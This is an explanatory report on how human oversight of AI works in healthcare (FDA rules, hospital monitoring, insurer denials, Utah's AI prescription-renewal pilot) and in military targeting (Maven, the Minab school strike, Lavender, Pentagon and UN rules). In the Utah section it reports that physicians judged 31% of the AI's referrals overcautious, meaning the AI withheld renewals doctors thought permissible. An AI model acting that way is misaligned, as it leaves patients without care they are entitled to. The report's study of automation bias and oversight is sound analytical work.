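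For less urgent decisions, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what the software is for, which information it uses and how they tested it. The software should also point out missing patient information. These recommendations aren't binding, and they only make it possible for clinicians to check the software's advice. The physicians tested by Qazi and colleagues could check the advice they got, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests. If every exempt program had to pass a test in which clinicians faced planted errors, the fourth criterion would rest on evidence about what clinicians do.

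Devices face more scrutiny. The FDA had listed more than 1,400 authorized AI devices by the end of 2025, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026). But the evidence behind a device may cover less than a user would assume. One authorized product, Caption Guidance, guides people through an ultrasound scan of the heart. In its main study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients. Experts found 98.8% of the scans adequate for judging the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber, but only 57.5% adequate for judging the size of a large vein that returns blood to the heart. The study didn't measure whether anyone got a better diagnosis.

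European law has no equivalent exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an independent body must generally assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment before it is sold. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of most AI in medical devices. Great Britain's 2002 regulations, which grew out of older EU directives, put much of this software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products, although the regulator has planned to tighten this.

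### At the hospital

A hospital can refuse to buy a tool or switch it off, but it needs to know how the tool performs on its own patients. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It recommends that hospitals ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will test it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. It also recommends that hospitals check for bias, train staff and name somebody to lead the use of AI.

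Testing has to continue after installation, because performance can drift as patients, equipment or the software change. Manufacturers can update some authorized devices under plans agreed in advance. Elnaeem advises departments to recheck a tool's measurements after each new version. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest checking tools that influence clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork.

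Drift is hard to detect when the condition is rare. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer, with software that used to catch 90% of cancers. If that rate has dropped to 70%, the software will still miss two or fewer of the 10 about 38% of the time, which would look normal. To detect the drop, the clinic would have to combine results over a longer period or with other clinics. It would also have to follow up the women whose scans the software didn't flag, since any missed cancers would be among them.

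Hospitals can also learn from each other's mistakes. The Joint Commission and CHAI want staff to record AI errors as they record other safety incidents. They also want hospitals to share these reports, without names, through an independent organization. They prefer voluntary reporting because they fear that regulation would hold back useful tools. However, nobody will know how many incidents go unreported, and doctors can't report wrong advice if they don't notice it is wrong.

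The guidance doesn't set a performance level below which a hospital should stop using a tool. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification that covers hospitals but not individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A certificate is therefore evidence that a hospital has a process for managing AI, but not that its tools are accurate.

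### At the bedside

The clinician is usually the last person who can stop a bad recommendation before it affects the patient. The World Health Organization published guidance on AI in health in 2021 and on large generative models in 2024. According to Elnaeem, the organization warned against automation bias and handing clinical judgment to AI without supervision.

Professional bodies' main safeguard is to require a named person to sign the report. In the US, a physician signs the final ultrasound report, and the American Institute of Ultrasound in Medicine requires it to note any significant difference from the preliminary report. In the UK, suitably trained sonographers (specialists who perform ultrasound scans) can sign reports themselves. Elnaeem found no framework that transfers any of this accountability to software.

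A signature rule establishes who is accountable but doesn't specify what the signer should check. Elnaeem offers more practical advice, which is that sonographers should treat every automatic measurement as provisional, confirm that the software has placed its markers on the right anatomy, and measure again by hand if in doubt. Elnaeem also labels each recommendation by its basis, such as a legal requirement, direct evidence from ultrasound or the author's judgment. More guidelines should do this, because readers can easily assume that sensible advice has been tested.

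### When an insurer refuses to pay

US health insurers often review whether a treatment is medically necessary, and a refusal can block care that a doctor has already chosen. The main worry is how quickly insurers do this. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) cites ProPublica's reporting that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022. An algorithm called PxDx had selected the claims. At 1.2 seconds each, a doctor could reject 60,000 claims in 20 hours. Customers who sued say that a single medical director rejected that many in one month, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023).

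Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so if the figures are right, Cigna's doctors were approving the algorithm's output in bulk. Axios reported that about 80% of appeals against the denials succeeded, although people with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. In March 2025 a federal judge let the customers' class action proceed. Courthouse News explains that a ruling at that stage doesn't decide whether the allegations are true.

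California responded to insurers' growing use of AI with the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024).

 

The law bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed professional may do so, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The insurer must give the treating doctor the name and direct phone number of the person responsible. The state can also inspect the AI tool.

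The law sets deadlines for these decisions (five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases) but no minimum time for a review. California already gave such decisions to licensed clinicians before SB 1120, and the Cigna customers complain that doctors signed without reviewing claims individually. A law that only requires a clinician to decide can't prevent that. The phone number may help more, because a treating doctor can call and ask the reviewer for their reasons.

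Seven states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, joining six that already had them, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The laws differ in how strictly they limit AI. Nebraska forbids insurers to use AI output as the sole basis for a denial, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026), so an insurer might comply by having a person glance at the denial. The American Medical Association notes that Texas forbids an automated system to make an adverse decision even "partly". In Arizona, a medical director must issue any denial in writing and explain it, according to the Arizona House of Representatives, which takes longer than a glance unless a language model drafts the explanation.

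These laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that seeks to override most state regulation of AI, according to KFF Health News' *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance*. He argues in the order that excessive state rules hold back American companies.

### Prescriptions without a doctor

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). State officials waived the rules that reserve prescribing to licensed professionals, and the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

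The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds a problem, it transfers the patient to a Doctronic doctor.

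Human review is meant to shrink in stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, Healthesystems reports. For the next 1,000, clinicians review every renewal after it is sent, when the patient may already have taken the drug. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that doctors were still reviewing every order in July, but that Doctronic expected to fully automate refills soon.

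The early results therefore describe AI whose decisions were reviewed by doctors. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. At these rates, out of 1,000 requests, the AI would have renewed about 65 for which a doctor wanted more information and referred about 87 that doctors thought it could have renewed.

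Those 65 aren't necessarily dangerous. After about three months, the Utah office had received no reports of serious incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its clinicians as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small. The reviewers also worked from information the AI had gathered, so they could have missed the same things it did. Even if all 250 patients in the first phase avoided serious harm, the true rate of serious harm with a doctor checking every renewal could be as high as about 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

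Supporters argue that without the chatbot, patients often get no renewal and run out of medicine because they can't get or afford an appointment. The chatbot works at any hour and in several languages. These benefits are plausible, but the Utah office doesn't yet have robust evidence for them.

In March, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the program, because drugs that were safe last year can cause side effects or interact with new ones. The board's head said they had learned of the program from the news. None of the five AI specialists who oversee it is a doctor. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't oppose AI prescribing but thinks it should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

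Part of the dispute is about what the AI should be compared with. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to the patient's full health record, and weighs the advantages against how clinicians ordinarily renew prescriptions. That is a reasonable comparison, since a busy doctor may also approve a renewal after a glance. But nobody has yet published a trial comparing AI renewals with clinicians' renewals. Utah has begun an independent review and has also expanded the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state had pilots with three more companies and two large health systems had signed on.

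### Measured safeguards and assumed ones

The Swedish screening trial, MASAI, is the best example of a safeguard with measured outcomes, because it tested both the AI and the rule for when a second radiologist reads a scan. Studies for device authorization also provide measurements, though sometimes of something as limited as image quality. Local validation and monitoring can produce good evidence, but only in hospitals that do them and follow up enough patients.

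The FDA's fourth criterion, professional signature rules and the insurance laws all rely on a clinician's check that hardly anyone measures. Utah's pilot has faults, but it does count how often doctors disagree with the AI. States could similarly require insurers to publish how long their reviewers spend on each denial and how often appeals succeed. Hospitals could record how often clinicians overrule each tool and, where the outcome later becomes clear, whether the clinician or the tool was right.

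## How has AI targeting affected human judgment in war?

AI lets armies propose targets much faster, which leaves people less time to judge each one unless the army adds reviewers. Little public evidence shows how well people judge targets under these conditions. The best-documented case is a US strike on an Iranian school in February 2026. It began with an outdated record, which people had several chances to correct before and after software recommended the site.

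### From a database entry to a strike

A building can become a target years before anyone attacks it. The US military keeps databases that record what each site is and who uses it. The main one, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on staff entering information by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees MIDB, is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system.

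Planners use this information to build target lists. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list compiled over decades, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Military lawyers examine the list and would remove a building they knew was a school. An optional step called target vetting checks whether the intelligence itself is accurate. Reviewers look at the target again in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. A commander then decides whether to strike.

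The Maven Smart System, Palantir's intelligence platform, helps with most of the planning before that decision. It suggests targets and helps staff rank them and choose weapons. It also summarises documents using large language models, including Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, has been in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military use. Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can't correct the official databases, so if a building's entry is wrong, it can recommend the building as a target, and somebody has to notice the mistake before the commander approves the strike.

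### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The school had once shared a compound with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show them together in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In 2019, an American analyst recorded the changes in a digital intelligence tool. The tool wasn't connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, The Decoder reports. Staff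 reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry, which still described a military site.

The military had another chance to catch the error just before the war. The Pentagon's target-development software displayed warnings that intelligence about some Iranian sites was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed these warnings in the rush to provide targets, according to sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the reason was "expediency".

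Maven then included the school among the sites it recommended for the first day, Bloomberg reported, citing people involved in the military's internal review. According to EconoTimes's account of that report, these people said some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare a proposed target list from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, didn't assess the site.

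Bloomberg's sources don't explain exactly how this trust affected the decision. A planner may have taken the recommendation as confirmation that the site was a naval base. But if Maven got that label from the same database, its recommendation wasn't an independent check.

Counts of the dead differ. The UN mission reported 157, including 123 children. O'Connor (2026) gives 156, including 120 children, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. According to Cohen, Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, but didn't present this as a final count.

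O'Connor reports that the Pentagon still hadn't published its inquiry on November 26. According to members of Congress, the investigating officer had submitted a first version in April, and Central Command had held it since. As of early July, the Pentagon also hadn't ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage and was taking longer because the failures went back years. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on November 3. Because the inquiry hasn't been published, most of what is known about the strike comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame.

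### Was the error human?

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it was probably a common human mistake. Former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti much the same. They blamed analysts who had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to add it to the database. On this view, AI would have been less likely to make the mistake because it can examine far more information. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

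The officials are probably right about where the error began. The entry was wrong because people hadn't updated it. But that doesn't rule out automation bias when other people later decided whether to trust a recommendation based on the entry. The officials also made their comments about six months before Bloomberg reported that some staff had relied on Maven too much. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believes a person made the final decision, but this doesn't rule out automation bias either, because a person can make the final decision by approving a recommendation without checking it.

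Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon program the system is named after, takes both problems seriously. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and he told Albergotti that people risk becoming "overly reliant on machine outputs". He also said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. If he is right, the military had lost some of its ability to check targets before Maven arrived, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

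Human Rights Watch (2026) rejects the idea that the strike on a school was a "blameless mistake", because the law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions whether or not anyone meant to hit it.

### How long a reviewer has

The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. One team reviewing them all without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Neither this figure nor the average of one target every four minutes over the longer campaign measures actual review time, because many people shared the work and did some of it in advance. Spending half an hour on each target that day would have taken one team 500 hours, so the military would have needed about 21 teams working around the clock. It hasn't disclosed how many it had.

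Preparing targets in advance saves time only if the facts about them haven't changed. In Minab the facts had changed, so the final review mattered more than the years of preparation before it.

Maven also reduces the number of people involved. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that before the war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. That is impressively efficient, but it doesn't show whether 20 people notice as many mistakes as 2,000 would. A larger cell might have included someone who knew about a school.

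### Lavender

Very short reviews were also the main allegation in reporting on Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

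If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking that a target is male would have caught few of these errors, because many civilians are men.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, also think that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

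If that explanation is right, the commander who set the threshold, rather than the analyst, made the important judgment. That wouldn't show that the threshold was reasonable, or that analysts had evidence beyond what Lavender supplied. Outsiders would need records of review times and rejected targets to settle the dispute.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Soldiers made fatal errors with targeting software long before today's AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which relied on older automation, shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a Patriot classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile, and the Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. On April 2, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy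 F/A-18 after the system misidentified it as a missile, killing the pilot.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This might be sensible under heavy missile attack, when hesitation could be fatal. But in the main phase of the war, Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

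Base rates matter here as they do in breast screening. Suppose the system misclassified only one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile (an invented rate). It would give about four false missile warnings alongside the nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. An operator could therefore be wrong to fire at everything the software classified as a missile, even if it was extremely accurate.

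### Civilian deaths before and after Maven

Early versions of Maven used computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to find people and vehicles in drone footage. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third, named Barakat, lost his right arm. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the three were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. If he is right, the software found a real vehicle and people wrongly judged it to be a threat, perhaps because they had so little time to learn who was inside.

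Shabibi also looked for a wider pattern in Somalia, where Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017. The investigation used records from Airwars, which tracks civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for alleged US strikes in the two years on either side of that date.

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
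|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike, but the totals are small enough that a few especially deadly attacks could explain the difference.

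Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike wouldn't harm civilians. This change alone could explain both more strikes and more deaths per strike. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody can compare them with other strikes. The figures are therefore weak evidence that Maven caused civilian deaths. They do count against the claim that it made strikes noticeably safer, although deaths might have risen even more without it.

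### Experiments with civilians and cadets

Researchers have rarely tested how soldiers respond to AI advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn started with civilians. Their 2024 paper, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, reports a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with a limit of seven or ten seconds for each.

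In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

People with the least AI background were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Automation bias was greatest among those with a little more knowledge and experience, and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

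In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Those rounds include ones in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

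Cadets were also more influenced by how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% versus 4.6%). Civilians changed theirs about equally often for both (11.7% versus 11.4%).

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but that may not fully account for the difference in skill. The surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT was released between them.

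Cadets weren't clearly better than civilians at accepting good advice. Kahn and colleagues classify 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the civilians' as algorithm aversion, meaning that the advice was correct and the person didn't switch to it. These figures are suspiciously high, because only about half of the recommendations were correct. They seem to include trials in which the person had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

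The task was also easier to check than many military decisions. In the rounds used to measure automation bias, every participant had a guide to compare the aircraft with, which gave them independent evidence. No commander was waiting for an answer, and nobody would die if it was wrong. The experiment suggests that future officers can often resist bad advice in those conditions. A planner in February who had only an old label and a recommendation based on it was in a much worse position to do so.

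### Can AI reduce civilian harm?

The most direct argument that AI could protect civilians comes from Minab. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts think that software could compare each target with public maps and flag anything unusual for a person to examine. Such a search might well have found the school. It would give the reviewer new evidence, unlike a recommendation based on the same database.

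The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the Minab strike. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more public information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing old targets. These changes address the right problem, but no published results show how many errors they catch or how often they raise false alarms. Warnings about old intelligence existed before the strike, and commanders bypassed them.

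People have also wrongly rejected correct information from machines. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Aegis was older automation, but the case shows that civilians can die because people trust a machine too little.

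Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In poor conditions, such as bad weather, it was right less than 30% of the time. Maven has probably improved since then, and recognising an object is only part of deciding whether to attack it. Still, Maven's supporters haven't produced comparable figures showing that strikes planned with it harm fewer civilians.

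Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies existing military tasks. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. He also said that militaries rarely ask for AI features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them.

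## What rules keep human judgment over the use of force?

International humanitarian law (IHL) already requires people to check what they attack, whatever software they use. Most newer rules and proposals deal with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. They mostly don't cover software that recommends a target and waits for a person to approve it. US planners were using this kind of software when they struck the school in Minab.

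### What the law of war requires

An attacker has three main duties under international humanitarian law. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians.

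Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* applies these duties to Minab. A building is a military objective only if it contributes to military action "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so its use ten years ago doesn't count. If attackers are unsure whether a school is serving a military purpose, they must presume that it isn't. These rules come from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard the rules as customary law.

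Which precautions are feasible depends on the time and resources available, so soldiers under fire can check less than planners with months to prepare. The United States also holds that an attack is lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. A planner who approves a recommendation after a glance may sincerely believe this, but sincerity doesn't make the belief reasonable. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile the Minab strike with the duty of precaution, because the building couldn't move and unclassified satellite images showed what it had become.

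These duties fall on people partly because the protocol addresses those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and software can't owe a legal duty or be punished for breaching one. Proportionality also involves comparing things that have no common unit, such as a bridge's value to an enemy army and the lives of families in the flats beside it. Software can estimate how many people would die, but a person has to decide whether that is too many. A commander could set a limit in advance, as supporters of control by design propose, but the judgment would still be the commander's.

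IHL therefore applies to decision support as fully as to any other way of choosing targets. But it doesn't specify how long a review should take or what evidence a reviewer needs, so armies have to settle both in their own policies.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

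The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input. This includes weapons with a human on the loop, who can override them. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that a person has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" doesn't.

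Both kinds of weapon must go through realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and more testing after software changes. If they can't finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, they must stop or request further input. The armed services must certify that operators have trained to use these weapons with appropriate judgment. The controls must show operators what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions on and off.

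Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three before the military puts them to use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships by attacking objects rather than people, such as guns that fire at incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

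The phrase "appropriate levels" is deliberately loose. A 2018 government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no fixed level of judgment suits every situation. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity when it reissued the directive. Some flexibility makes sense, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile while planners may have months to study a building. But the Pentagon could have set a different minimum for each situation and did not. The design rule also requires only that the weapon *allow* judgment, without requiring anyone to exercise it.

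An article in War on the Rocks defends the US approach. It points out that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon, and argues that the phrase "human in the loop" wrongly implies constant supervision, which even conventional weapons don't have. On this view, people exercise their judgment when they authorise force, before they deploy the weapon. It adds that US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, so an operator might be unable to supervise the weapon. The comparison with conventional weapons is fair for a missile that lands ten minutes after launch, but less convincing for a weapon that searches a wide area for a day, because the facts the commander relied on may have changed by the time it attacks.

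### The gap for decision support

The directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, such as Maven, which can recommend a thousand targets without firing at any of them. If an officer picks one and orders a missile strike, the missile is at most a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person selected its target. The directive therefore doesn't require anyone to test how often officers notice a bad recommendation. The Pentagon's general principles for AI do call for testing and human responsibility, but they are too broad to specify how an officer should review a target.

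Even for weapons, the classification depends on intention. If the military doesn't intend a weapon to work autonomously in any mode, it counts as semi-autonomous and doesn't need senior review. According to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), the military has fielded some weapons that can act autonomously but are classified as semi-autonomous.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This could bring targeting software under the directive's testing rules, but it would be hard to decide which software to leave out, since even a map viewer helps planners choose targets. A narrower rule for software that nominates or ranks targets would be more practical.

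The US Senate is considering another way to close the gap. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June would make the Pentagon "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", which is stronger than requiring a design that allows it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the process includes such judgment, which would cover decision support. The bill had yet to reach the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it, and it doesn't describe what this judgment would look like. That omission matters because, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses told Congress in September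 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI.

### Has the directive changed in 2026?

President Trump has ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The update was still pending in late July, according to Tan, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published one since.

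The memorandum calls for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for reliable, controllable systems and accountable commanders. The new directive could therefore be looser, or just quicker to apply. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks. Gallego also asked how the update would prevent AI-recommended targets from leading to attacks on US troops, a question outside the current directive's scope.

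### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states in November to act now to preserve such control. Article 36, the British campaign group that popularised the phrase, set out the main elements of this control in 2016. The technology should be predictable, and its users should have accurate information about how it works and where they are using it. People should be able to judge and intervene in time, and somebody should be accountable.

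In 2021, the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict well enough, and those designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limiting the types of target, the duration and area of an attack, and use near civilians, and requiring supervision by someone who can switch the weapon off.

Suppose an army wants a drone that hunts enemy soldiers across 100 square kilometres for 12 hours. The Pentagon could approve it under Directive 3000.09 if it passed the tests and the senior review. The Red Cross would ban it because it targets people. Both would probably accept a ship's gun that shoots down missiles.

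"Meaningful" human control is no more precise than "appropriate" human judgment, and a government could claim either for almost any weapon. The Red Cross's limits on time, area and targets are more useful because an outsider could check whether a weapon stays within them. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the different wording used by the United States, Britain and NATO. Because of these differences, partners in the same operation may be working to different standards.

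Article 36's elements would suit decision support well. An officer with accurate information about a building and enough time to judge it would have much of what fair use requires. But campaigners developed the idea for weapons, and the treaty they want is also about weapons.

### The UN conference of November 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

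Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, according to the legal news site JURIST. Midway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST more cautiously describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Most participating governments argued that the people who wrote the existing laws of war didn't have automated targeting in mind.

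Russia contended that IHL already governs these weapons, and raised procedural objections. It cited its earlier paper arguing that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. The June memorandum suggests that this is partly because the administration thinks its rivals use military AI with little regard for human oversight. A government that believes this will expect its rivals to ignore a treaty that other countries obey.

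Russia is right that international humanitarian law already applies. The disagreement is about whether its general duties are enough. Minab is evidence that planners can fail to verify a target even though the law requires it, and they might ignore a new treaty too. But it is easier to prove that an army broke a specific limit than that it failed to do everything "feasible".

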